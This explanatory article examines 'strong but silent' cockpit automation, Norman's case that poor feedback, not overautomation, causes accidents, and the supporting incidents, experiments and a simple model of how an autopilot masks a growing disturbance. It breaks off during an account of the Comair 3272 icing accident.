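# Strong but silent automation and the case for communicative feedback

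## What is strong but silent automation?

Strong but silent automation is automatic equipment that can do a great deal on its own but gives the people responsible for it little usable information about what it is doing or will do next. The term comes from research on airline cockpits, where computers took over much of the flying during the 1980s. Researchers have since found the same pattern in hospitals and financial trading.

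The 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011, which happened before the term was coined, illustrates what "silent" means. On a clear December night, the crew were preparing to land at Miami when a landing gear light failed to come on. Controllers sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet while the crew investigated. The autopilot was flying, and the captain and first officer removed the lamp fitting and had trouble putting it back together. At some point the autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft went into a slow descending spiral. The crew flew into the ground without noticing that they had left their altitude. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) lists the information available to them: a full set of instruments, the view outside, an altitude alert whose chime is on the cockpit voice recording, and an ambiguous question from a radar operator who had seen the descent.

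That autopilot was silent but hardly strong, since it had stopped doing anything. Cases are harder when the equipment is still acting and has real power over the outcome, but the people in charge have lost track of what it is doing.

### The basic terms

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing independently what a person used to do. Wiener and Curry pointed out that this role includes every cockpit warning as well as the autopilot, because a warning system monitors something a pilot would otherwise have to watch. A computer can fly the aircraft while the pilot monitors it, or it can monitor the pilot's flying. An aircraft can have extensive automation of control with little automation of monitoring, or the reverse.

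An automated system's authority is what it may do without human approval and how strongly it can act. A mode is a setting that determines how the system behaves and interprets commands. For example, an airliner in "heading select" mode turns to whatever compass heading the pilot dials in, whereas in "lateral navigation" mode it follows a route stored in its computer.

The resulting work is supervisory control, in which a person instructs and watches an automatic system that does the direct controlling. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe this work on an airliner with a flight management system, the computer that plans and flies the route. The pilots enter a sequence of targets and switch on the appropriate modes. The aircraft then works through the targets with no further action from them unless the plan changes or something unexpected happens.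 The pilot risks dropping out of the loop, which means losing track of the system's state and so being slow to detect or handle trouble.

Feedback keeps a supervisor in the loop. It is information that reaches a person about what a system is doing and with what effect. The chime over the Everglades sounded, but by this definition it gave the crew no feedback, because none of them took it in.

### Strong, silent, difficult to direct

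Woods and Sarter (1998) described cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short" in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA on several years of studies with airline pilots. They later shortened this to "strong, silent, difficult to direct". A machine can have one of these properties without the others.

Strong automation has the authority to act on its own. Even a simple device can have this authority, as an accident in the 1970s shows. A Nord 262, a small twin-engine airliner, took off from Los Angeles with an "autofeather" mechanism, which senses a loss of engine power after takeoff and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind to cut their drag. It was meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. According to Wiener and Curry, a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism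 broke, and the device feathered the propeller of the right engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, the one still driving the aircraft, and the flight ended in a fatal ditching in the Pacific. The mechanism responded as designed for an engine failure, but its reading was wrong, and it could act without anyone confirming that reading.

Silence means low observability, a term examined below. It is not always a defect. For example, an airliner's yaw damper suppresses a side-to-side oscillation that is usually too fast for a human pilot to control. The crew does not regulate the damper, and no pilot in these studies complains of having to guess what it is doing. Silence becomes dangerous when somebody may have to intervene, and the need to intervene grows with the machine's authority and with the number of situations its designers did not foresee.

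The last of the three properties is directability, which is how easily people can change what the automation is doing without switching it off. One pilot described a failure of directability to Sarter and Woods. The aircraft was on its final approach, in a mode that follows radio beams down to the runway, when air traffic control suddenly told the crew to stay at their current altitude and turn left by 90 degrees. The crew selected the modes that hold altitude and heading, but neither engaged, so they eventually turned off all the automatic flight systems. They knew what the aircraft was doing and what they wanted instead, so better information would not have been enough. Woods and Sarter argue more generally that people who can see a machine's mistake, but can correct it only by taking over completely, are not much better off for seeing it. They also usually have to take over in the middle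 of the difficulty, without the computer's help.

### Observability and data availability

Data are available if they are present somewhere, in some form. Woods and Sarter use the term "observability" for how little mental work it takes to understand what the data mean. A panel can therefore show a correct, brightly lit reading and still have low observability if the operator has to work hard to interpret it.

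A fuel example from Wiener and Curry illustrates the difference. An aircraft is 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles per hour and burning 100 gallons of fuel an hour, with 40 gallons left. The remaining flight will take 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 hours and require 0.5 × 100 = 50 gallons, so the aircraft cannot reach its destination. The pilot may have all four numbers in view but must still do the calculation to discover this. A map with a ring drawn at the distance where the fuel runs out would use the same four numbers to show it at a glance.

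Woods and Sarter treat observability as a relation between the data, the observer and the circumstances, because whether a pilot works out what the data imply depends on what else is going on. No one can therefore judge it from the display alone. Their test is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for. They found that the mode indications on airliners of the time, which were small labels on the main flight display, did badly on this test. One pilot told them that changes could always sneak in "unless you stare at it". The moving map, which shows the aircraft's planned track ahead of it, did well, because a pilot checking one thing on it was likely to see that another was wrong. Both displays were accurate, but the labels gave the current setting and left the pilot to work out what would follow from it.

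The Flight Safety Foundation (1989), a nonprofit that promotes aviation safety, had made a similar observation about screen formats and colour codes in an article on the new cockpits. It noted that pilots can receive information from a machine without understanding it.

Automation can be silent even when it produces many signals. By Wiener and Curry's count, the Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and cautions by 1980 and the 747 had 455, and a single fault could set off many of them at once. Adding another makes more data available but may well lower observability, because the crew has one more signal to sort through before finding the one that matters.

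### The questions pilots asked

Some of the best evidence about silent automation comes from how pilots talked about it. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported on a three-year study of crews flying the Boeing 757 at two American airlines. The 757 was one of the first airliners to replace most of its dials with computer screens. The crews liked the aircraft but were less sure how automation had affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight.

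The study is best known for a few questions that writers on automation have repeated since, in varying wording. A lecture slide headed *Wiener (1989)* lists three: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Woods and Sarter drew on their own conversations with pilots to add "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?", along with some complaints, such as a wish that the machine would stop interrupting when the pilot was busy.

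The questions about what the machine is doing now and what it will do next concern observability, and the one about stopping it concerns directability. The "why" question is harder to classify. A display can show the present mode and, with some effort, the coming one, but a pilot who asks why needs a mental model, a working idea of how the system gets from its inputs to its actions. The complaint about interruptions is about too much communication, since a machine that gave all this information unprompted, at any moment, would also be bad to work with.

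According to Sarter and Woods' account of the survey, about 55 percent of pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. The pilots were volunteers, and their answers do not show whether the surprises were minor or alarming. Still, they were experienced professionals, and Wiener stated in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, a conference summary of the cockpit studies, that the equipment performed as advertised and was highly reliable. Pilots had less physical work to do and more planning, choosing and monitoring.

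### Promises, problems and ironies

Airlines had good reasons to automate. Wiener and Curry name cheap microprocessors, safety and money. Records attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error, and fuel prices were rising so fast that, for one large American carrier, a 3 percent saving in fuel could have raised profits by 23 percent. They also credited automatic equipment with real gains. After the United States required ground-proximity warning devices in 1974, collisions with terrain fell dramatically, even though the devices gave false alarms that pilots hated. But they also described skills that faded, alarms that crews ignored, and equipment that failed so gently that nobody noticed. They suspected that cockpits might already be more automated than was best. Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* still calls their questions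 timeless and recommends them to pilots and manufacturers.

Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about chemical plants and power stations, gave a deeper analysis in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She began with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to design the operator out. The designer automates every task he can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too difficult to automate, and the designer has often given little thought to how a person is supposed to do them.

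One task that automation leaves to operators is taking over when things go wrong. Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is currently doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so. A takeover also calls for more skill than normal running, because something is usually already wrong.

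The other task left to the operator is monitoring, which Bainbridge thought close to impossible. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators write down readings at regular intervals, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person also cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, because it is used precisely where it can decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

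Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies, and not all of them apply neatly to its subject. The half-hour figure comes from vigilance research, which, as Wiener and Curry had already noted, mostly tested simple perception, such as spotting a light. Monitoring a flight takes more thought, and they considered it an open question whether attention decays in the same way. The argument about takeover does not depend on the figure, because it requires only two claims that are hard to dispute, that unused skills fade and that understanding the current situation takes time.

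### Three remedies

If automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and the least preparation for them, one obvious response is to automate less. Some in the industry supported this. FlightGlobal quotes a comment from 1994, after a decade of screen-based cockpits, that pilots have to act to stay aware and that perhaps their workload should increase. But the evidence does not always favour manual control. In experiments cited by Bainbridge, people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. According to a later Flight Safety Foundation article, "un-automating" aircraft is also unrealistic if aviation is to fit more flights into the same airspace and cut its noise and carbon emissions.

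Another response is to train people better instead of changing the machines. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they had too little time to teach systems that kept growing, so they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest while flying passengers. When training did improve, airlines under competitive pressure tended to use the gains to shorten courses. Even with more money, training could not cover everything because, as Bainbridge observed, no one can be taught about system properties that nobody yet knows.

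The remaining proposal is to change how machines communicate. Woods and Sarter described the accidents as failures of coordination between pilot and automation, rejecting the usual choice of blaming either the pilot or the amount of automation. On that view, a machine with more authority should give its users more feedback, in a form they can absorb while busy. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman had argued for feedback in 1990, in response to people who thought cockpits had too much automation.

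## Was Norman right that the fault is poor feedback and not too much automation?

Norman wrote *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) for a Royal Society meeting on high-risk situations, and it was published in 1990. He accepted most of what Bainbridge and the critics of automated cockpits had observed, though he pointed out that accident rates had fallen as airlines automated. He disagreed with them about the cause of the remaining problems. He argued that the equipment usually works properly but gives the people in charge too little information about what it is doing, so they are unprepared when a situation exceeds what the equipment can handle.

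The critics blamed "overautomation". Under manual control, people had to watch and adjust everything themselves, which overloaded them but kept them up to date. If losing that activity causes the harm, people need some of the work back, but if Norman is right, a crew can leave the work to the machine as long as it keeps them informed. The two explanations call for different cockpit designs, so it matters which one Norman's three incidents and two thought experiments support.

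### The China Airlines dive

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying to Los Angeles on autopilot at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. In Norman's account, the loss was slow and would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged. For Norman, the important fact is that the autopilot had been countering a growing problem without alerting the crew.

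The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a different account. The crew knew about the engine problem almost from the start. The flight engineer saw that the engine was not responding to its throttle, told the captain, and later tried to restart it. Automatic flight ended 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the first effects of the uneven thrust, which the board considered more than enough time to prevent the upset. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights of the same aircraft, and both crews had continued to their destinations. The captain disconnected the autopilot himself because the airspeed was falling and he wanted to lower the nose faster.

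The captain did not know how much correction the autopilot was applying. The autopilot could roll the aircraft but could not control the rudder, which a pilot would normally use to balance a dead engine. By the end, it was holding the control wheel almost 23 degrees to the left. According to his training manual, the captain should have trimmed the rudder and disengaged the autopilot while doing so. He did neither, and his attention narrowed to the airspeed indicator. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right, which was shown on the instrument directly beside the airspeed indicator.

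The board gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, but also wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Both sides can therefore cite this accident. For most of the 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the wings stayed nearly level and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the airspeed, the turned wheel was the only sign in the cockpit that control was getting worse. A remark from the autopilot would have been valuable then. During the last 20 seconds or so, however, the bank grew from about 20 degrees to more than 45, and the captain was not looking at the working instrument that displayed it.

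The board also drew a different lesson from Norman's, one that matches the critics' remedy of more flying by hand. It thought the captain would probably have been more alert to the uneven forces if he had taken the controls when the trouble began, because he would have had to counter those forces himself.

### The captain who did not answer

The China Airlines flight involved both automation and a lack of feedback, so the case cannot show which of them caused the accident. To separate their effects, Norman turned to a crash that involved no automation.

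On the night of 17 June 1979, an Air New England Twin Otter, a small commuter aircraft, was approaching Hyannis on Cape Cod in fog and drizzle with the captain flying. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that the first officer made seven callouts, the last "100 feet below" the minimum height for the approach. The captain acknowledged none of them. The aircraft flew into woods a mile and a half short of the runway, killing the captain and injuring everyone else on board.

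Norman attributes the first officer's inaction to the captain's habits. The captain, whom he describes as president of the airline, had only just hired the first officer. The captain often flew low and hardly ever answered callouts, although the regulations required him to. The first officer therefore failed to realise that the captain was incapacitated and possibly dead from a heart attack.

The NTSB was more cautious. It believed that the captain's "degraded physiological condition" had seriously impaired him, but it could not conclusively establish why the crew had failed to react. It named that failure as the probable cause and poor crew coordination as a contributing cause. Fatigue may also have contributed. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the two men had reported for duty at 8:45 that morning for 12 flights and learned that evening that they had more to do, which visibly upset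 the captain.

The crash shows that a crew can lose track of a flight even when automation plays no part, but it does not show that automation is harmless where it is present. The case does explain well how silence misleads. A missing reply is a warning only if replies normally come. This captain rarely replied, so his silence on the last approach seemed no different from usual. In a later essay, *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* (1992), Norman called him "the strong, silent type" and applied the same description to machines that take control and do not report what is happening.

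Norman also drew on a United Airlines simulator study cited in the NTSB's report on the crash. Captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated while flying an approach, and the researchers watched how the rest of the crew responded. In 25 percent of cases, the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The other crew members took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were markedly reluctant to take over.

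Norman took these results as confirmation that a silent partner is dangerous, whether it is a person or a machine. They also create a difficulty for him, because he uses the human crew as his model of good communication, and a quarter of these crews did not communicate well enough to avoid hitting the ground. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) printed some pilots' jokes about the rank problem, including one that the captain is always right, even when wrong.

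Airlines improved matters through training. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* reports a much larger British study from 1984, in which instructors simulated more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations during routine pilot checks. The manual concludes that training can virtually eliminate the risk from such incapacitations in aircraft with more than one pilot. *Pilot Incapacitation Revisited* (Orlady, 1984) reached the same view. Even human crews, then, have to learn when to speak, when to expect an answer and what to do if none comes. Norman's standard is better read as a well-trained crew, and he specifies "an experienced, socialized crew" when he praises cockpit talk.

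### The fuel leak

Norman's remaining incident, which ended safely, comes from a February 1987 report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots can describe their own near-accidents. A three-engine airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet with the autopilot on. The second officer, who looked after the aircraft's systems, mentioned to the captain that he was feeding all the engines from tank number 2, but the level in tank number 3 was falling.

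The captain sent the second officer into the cabin to look at the wing. Meanwhile, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft started to roll. The second officer returned to say that fuel was pouring from the wing. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* adds that the captain thought they might lose the aircraft, and that the crew dumped fuel from the opposite wing and made an emergency landing.

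This is the fairest comparison of the three because it involves a silent machine and a talking person on the same flight. The autopilot countered the imbalance and gave no sign of it except the position of the wheel. The second officer saw a gauge falling and didn't know why, but he mentioned it aloud, which prompted the captain to investigate. Norman concludes that a remark can be useful before anyone has a diagnosis.

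The incident also shows a connection between the two explanations that Norman did not pursue, which is that more automation can reduce conversation by leaving fewer people in the crew. The pilots sat next to the turning wheel and noticed nothing until the second officer, whose job was to watch the fuel gauges, spoke up. Norman noted that newer airliners needed only two people to fly them. Automation had taken over the second officer's work, and so removed the crew member who raised the alarm in this incident.

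### The autopilot and the first officer

The incidents differ in many ways, so Norman used two thought experiments to try to hold everything constant except communication. In one, a captain hands control to the autopilot, and in the other, to the first officer, who flies by hand. The captain does equally little in both. Norman argued that from the captain's point of view, the first officer is a kind of automation too.

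Suppose an engine slowly loses power or a wing tank leaks. The autopilot compensates, and the crew find out only by chance. A first officer flying the plane would also compensate, but would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Norman thought the crew would then almost certainly catch the problem much earlier. If so, the captain's inactivity cannot explain the delay under autopilot, because the captain is just as inactive when the first officer is flying.

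This is the best argument in the paper. A pilot flying by hand both does the work and knows how it is going, and the thought experiments separate the two. Captains regularly let first officers fly, and nobody blames overautomation for that. Anyone who attributes cockpit accidents only to the captain not flying has to explain why it matters whether the autopilot or the first officer is flying instead.

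The argument depends, however, on the first officer in Norman's imagined example noticing that the corrections are growing and mentioning it. Norman had some support from his colleague Edwin Hutchins, who studied teams of navigators and found that their constant talk kept everyone informed, trained newcomers and caught errors. The United Airlines crews are evidence on the other side, and so, in a way, is the China Airlines flight. According to the NTSB, the first officer on that flight told the captain that the airspeed was dropping and later that the aircraft was banking to the right, but the captain still lost control.

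### Automation of middling intelligence

Norman thought designers leave out feedback to operators partly through insensitivity, but mainly because the automation works without it. An autopilot is already a feedback loop, which compares the aircraft's actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference. The designer's job is finished when the device works, and it works equally well whether or not anybody knows what it is doing. Operators need to know because equipment fails and unforeseen things happen. Telling them would be unnecessary only if the machine never failed and could handle every situation, in which case it would not need operators.

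Norman argued that existing automation had an intermediate level of intelligence. It was good enough to take over work from people but could not handle every abnormality, and it was nowhere near good enough to keep people informed the way colleagues do. He concluded that designers should make it either less intelligent or more so.

Making automation less intelligent means removing some of it, so that people do more of the work and get their feedback from doing it. Critics of overautomation wanted this, and Norman allowed for it in his opening paragraph, so his position was less combative than his title. But he leaned toward making automation more intelligent, writing that the trouble with it was probably that it was not powerful enough.

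Norman did not always distinguish between two meanings of "more intelligent". A more intelligent machine might handle more situations without help, or it might be better at recognising what is worth reporting and reporting it well. Improving only the first ability would produce a more capable machine that communicated no better, and people would face rarer but harder failures. Unless the machine becomes good enough to need no supervisor, Norman's argument supports improving its communication.

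Norman thought particular cases would be easy, since any competent computer scientist could write a program to report that an autopilot was applying more and more correction, or that fuel was disappearing. But the next anomaly would involve a different system. A machine that could detect anomalies in general, such as one tank draining when only another should be feeding the engines, would have to work out what the control settings imply. It would also have to monitor its own monitoring, and report problems without becoming what Norman called a nagging back-seat driver. He cited existing alarms, which sounded whenever a single instrument crossed a fixed threshold, as an example of how not to do it. He acknowledged that nobody in 1989 knew how to build the alternative.

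### The turned wheel

Norman conceded that the information was technically available in all three incidents, which complicates his thesis. The autopilots turned the control wheels in front of the pilots, and the first officer on Cape Cod could have seen the steep descent and high airspeed. But no person or device drew attention to these signs.

Norman had a little evidence that the wheel was a poor signal. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in NASA's full-motion Boeing 727 simulator. A footnote in his paper reports that the second officer failed to notice the wheel's position, even though he had read the incident report beforehand. But *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* describes the second officer as the NASA scientist who had set up the run and deliberately kept quiet about the leak, and says the two pilots missed the wheel. A flight chart clipped to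 the wheel tilted so far that reading it required turning one's head, yet neither pilot noticed. From the observer's seat, Norman could see the wheel drifting despite the small movements caused by simulated turbulence, but he was looking for it and had nothing else to do.

The difference matters because it is much more striking if a man who knows the story misses the sign than if two busy pilots do. Either way, this was a single run with nothing to compare it to. Norman promised in a footnote to carry out a careful replication and a formal experiment on the two thought experiments, but no report of either seems to have been published.

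The concession about available information also makes the thesis hard to test. If information counts as adequate feedback only when it gets through, then every missed sign is a feedback failure by definition. By that standard, even the China Airlines captain had poor feedback, though he did not look at a working instrument a few inches from the one he was staring at. Testing the thesis requires choosing the signals in advance and then checking whether people who are only watching do worse with them than people who are flying.

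### Does watching do harm by itself?

The rival view is that too much automation causes problems however good the feedback is. Bainbridge had already argued that people cannot watch a quiet process for long and that unused skills fade. Others add that people who have seen a machine work for hundreds of hours become complacent and stop checking it. Feedback is of limited use against these problems, because a complacent pilot may not take it in, and a pilot who does may no longer fly well enough to act on it.

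An experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gives some support to the worry about complacency. Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only their flight instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aided volunteers' response rate stayed well below that of the unaided ones. This is awkward for Norman because the automation he wanted would also be an aid, and people may monitor less once something else is monitoring for them. However, students in a basic simulator are a poor stand-in for airline crews, and the aid they were given may not have been a good one.

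Kessel and Wickens compared controlling with monitoring directly in *The Internal Model*. They had 16 people either control a moving system or watch an autopilot control it, and tested how well they detected sudden changes in how the system responded. They wanted to find out how much people learn from the feel of the controls and how much from what they see. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, a later review of such studies by van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), found that the results depend on the task. People controlling the system noticed changes sooner in simple tracking tasks, but in simulators of large jets, people who were only monitoring were quicker to notice that the aircraft had strayed from its heading or pitch, possibly because flying took up so much of the other group's attention.

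The same researchers, at Delft University of Technology, then ran an experiment that comes close to the one Norman had planned. It began as a master's thesis, van den Eijkel's *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (2023), which quotes Norman's imaginary first officer. Twenty airline pilots flew a moving simulator set up as a small twin-propeller aircraft. Each met two slowly developing problems, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot, with other scenarios in between to hide the pattern. In one problem, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds, and in the other, ice built up and made the nose tend to rise. The pilots spoke aloud as if to a co-pilot, and the researchers timed how long each took to mention that something was wrong.

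| Problem | Direct sign of it on the displays | Mean detection time, autopilot | Mean detection time, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Falling engine pressure reading | 20.4 seconds | 20.8 seconds |
| Icing | None | 77.7 seconds | 69.8 seconds |

For the engine failure, the difference is negligible (p = 0.888). On autopilot, 13 of the 20 pilots found the problem from the engine pressure reading, compared with 7 when flying by hand. The researchers suggest that the autopilot left them more attention for their instruments. As Norman's thesis predicts, the pilots did no worse on autopilot when they had a sign they could read.

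The icing produced no such sign. Pilots were on average about eight seconds slower on autopilot, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). The average understates the problem, because eight pilots on autopilot noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand.

Where the pilots kept their hands mattered more. As the autopilot corrected for the ice, it pushed the control column forward. Only two of the thirteen pilots who rested their hands on the column failed to notice anything before the stall, compared with six of the seven who did not rest their hands there. Van den Eijkel and colleagues found that pilots with their hands on the column noticed 23 seconds earlier on average. This favours Norman, because these pilots were still only monitoring, like the others, but being able to feel what the autopilot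 was doing helped them. The evidence is not conclusive, since the pilots chose where to put their hands and the more careful ones may have chosen the column.

One detail of the icing results counts against Norman. The two pilots who flew by hand and still missed the ice until the stall seem to have been correcting for it without realising. Norman's first officer is supposed to notice that the corrections are growing and say so, but one who corrects unconsciously would give no more warning than an autopilot.

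The Delft experiment cannot settle the rest of the dispute. Each run lasted between 8 and 12 minutes and the pilots knew they had to call out anything unusual, so complacency had no time to build up, and the experiment could not measure how skills fade over years. The engine failure and the icing also differed in more than their displays. The experiment compared flying with watching a machine, whereas Norman wanted to compare watching a machine with watching a colleague who talks. The results make it hard to argue that monitoring always delays detection, but they do not show whether feedback still works for someone who has come to trust a machine after thousands of uneventful hours.

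### Partly automated cars

Norman's emphasis changed when carmakers began to automate driving. In *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (2005), a column for the magazine *Interactions*, he recalled arguing that aviation should have either full automation or none, and that partial automation was unsound. The problem was worse in cars, because an airline crew may have minutes to respond to a failure, while a driver has perhaps a second. When a car is about to collide with something, he wrote, giving the driver the relevant information "is not the answer", because there is no time to use it.

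Norman went further in *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a keynote talk to a conference on automated vehicles. He favoured fully automated cars, which he expected to reduce accidents dramatically, but he saw danger in the transition to them. The American road safety agency then ranked vehicles from level 0, with no automation, to level 4, which needs no driver, and he saw the difficulties at levels 1 to 3. At those levels a driver may suddenly have to take over, as Bainbridge described, but with far less time to do it. At 60 miles per hour, the car covers about 90 feet every second while the driver tries to work out what has happened. Hutchins, who had written about self-driving cars with Norman, told PBS that nobody will buy a partly automated car to sit and monitor it.

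In the talk, Norman summarised his old paper as having argued that automation was "most dangerous when it was mostly there", because supervisors would learn complacency. That is a fair summary of his claim about when automation is most dangerous, but in the 1989 paper he explained the danger by a lack of feedback, and his argument did not rely on complacency. By 2014 he was saying that even highly trained people cannot monitor for long periods and then take over quickly, which is close to what the critics of overautomation had said all along.

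By 2014 Norman had changed his view, although he did not present it as a change. He still thought partial automation was the dangerous kind, and he still wanted the car to warn the driver when its automation was nearing its limits, in some natural way, as parking sensors do when they beep faster near an obstacle. But he no longer expected feedback to be enough for someone who only supervised. He now wanted "collaboration, not supervision", in which the person keeps making the high-level decisions and the machine carries them out precisely. In the 1989 thought experiment, the captain could sit back as long as the first officer kept talking. Norman now wanted the driver to keep deciding where to turn and how fast to travel, because a warning from the car might come too late or reach someone who had stopped paying attention.

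## How does an autopilot hide a growing problem, and when should it speak?

An autopilot can hide a growing problem by working properly. If whatever is pushing the aircraft off course gets worse, the autopilot applies more control and the aircraft keeps flying normally. This happened in both the China Airlines dive and the fuel leak, and a little algebra shows why the crews had so few signs of trouble.

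### A model of silent compensation

Suppose something, such as a fuel leak in one wing, is pushing an aircraft into a roll. Let *d* be the degrees of control needed to cancel the push exactly, growing by *r* degrees every minute. The autopilot applies *u* degrees of control. The remaining push, *d* − *u*, is all that a crew could detect from the way the aircraft flies.

The autopilot changes its correction in proportion to the remainder:

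rate of change of *u* = *k* × (*d* − *u*)

The constant *k* measures how quickly the autopilot responds. At first the push grows faster than the correction, so the remainder increases. A larger remainder makes the autopilot add control faster, until the correction grows as fast as the push. Then *k* × (*d* − *u*) = *r*, so the remainder settles at *r*/*k*. Meanwhile *u* keeps climbing at *r* degrees a minute and reaches *U*, the most control the autopilot can apply, after about *U*/*r* minutes.

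In an invented example, *r* is 0.5 degrees a minute, *k* is 2 per minute and *U* is 20 degrees. The remainder settles at 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 degrees within a couple of minutes, and the correction reaches its limit after about 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 minutes. Throughout that time, the aircraft behaves as if its imbalance were only a quarter of a degree. If the autopilot then disconnects, its correction disappears and the pilot suddenly has to handle about 20 degrees of imbalance, roughly 80 times what the crew could have noticed a moment earlier.

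Making the autopilot more responsive does not help. Doubling *k* to 4 halves the remainder to 0.125 degrees, but the autopilot still reaches its limit after about 40 minutes, and the pilot is still left with about 20 degrees. An autopilot that holds the aircraft steadier therefore gives the crew less sign of trouble. Better displays of heading, bank and altitude would not help much either, because they show the result of the autopilot's work, which is nearly normal. The crew also need to see *u*, the autopilot's effort. In Norman's incidents, the turning control wheel did show this effort, but so poorly that pilots sitting next to it missed it.

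The model is much simpler than a real autopilot, which has to infer a disturbance from the aircraft's motion. Real disturbances also rarely grow at a constant rate, and an autopilot may disconnect for reasons other than reaching the limit of its control.

### How early a warning has to come

The simplest remedy is an alarm that sounds when the correction passes a fixed fraction of the limit, say 80 percent. In the example this is 16 degrees, which leaves 4 degrees of correction available. If the correction grows by half a degree a minute, the crew have 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 minutes to find the leak or prepare to take over. But the crew need enough time to respond, and a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee it. If the push grows ten times as fast, at 5 degrees a minute, the same alarm leaves 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 minutes, or 48 seconds.

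The autopilot could instead estimate how soon it will reach its limit, by dividing the remaining control by the rate at which the correction is growing, and warn the crew when that time falls below a set value. The table compares the 80 percent threshold with a warning set at two minutes.

| Growth of the disturbance | 80 percent threshold: correction when it sounds | 80 percent threshold: time left | Two-minute prediction: correction when it sounds | Two-minute prediction: time left |
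|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees a minute | 16 degrees | 8 minutes | 19 degrees | 2 minutes |
| 5 degrees a minute | 16 degrees | 48 seconds | 10 degrees | 2 minutes |

The prediction does better with the fast problem because it comes earlier, so the pilot who takes over then has 10 degrees of imbalance to handle instead of 16. With the slow problem, it comes later and leaves the pilot a larger imbalance. The prediction also depends on an estimate of the rate, which turbulence can easily distort. If a gust makes the autopilot add one degree of control in three seconds, the correction is momentarily growing at 20 degrees a minute, and an autopilot using only 5 degrees appears to be 45 seconds from its limit. Averaging the rate over a longer period removes most of these false predictions but shortens the warning time.

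Neither method catches a disturbance that grows at half a degree a minute to 15 degrees and stops. The correction never reaches the threshold, and the predicted time to the limit never falls below 10 minutes. The autopilot could hold the aircraft like this for hours, but a pilot who switched it off for an unrelated reason would get 15 degrees of imbalance without warning. A good warning therefore has to depend on how much correction the autopilot is applying, how fast that correction is growing and how long it has lasted.

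### Comair Flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, Comair Flight 3272, a twin-engine Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, was descending through cloud towards Detroit with 26 passengers and three crew. The first officer was flying it on autopilot. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) found that the aircraft carried no significant ice when it left its cruising altitude. Its performance began to deteriorate as it passed through 7,000 feet, about four and a half to five minutes before the crew lost control.

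The ice was probably thin and rough, like sandpaper. When NASA grew similar ice on a section of EMB-120 wing in a refrigerated wind tunnel, the layer was generally no more than a quarter of an inch thick and often hard to see. Yet in tests at the University of Illinois, grit covering only 5 to 10 percent of the area where ice would form cut a wing section's maximum lift by more than 30 percent.

The pilots had turned on the heating for the windshield and propellers, but probably not the rubber boots that inflate to crack ice off the wings. According to the FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a review of the accident, Comair's manual told pilots to wait for about half an inch of ice before inflating the boots. The airline, like much of the industry, feared that inflating them too soon would form the ice into a shell the boots could no longer break. Later tests found no evidence of this on the EMB-120.

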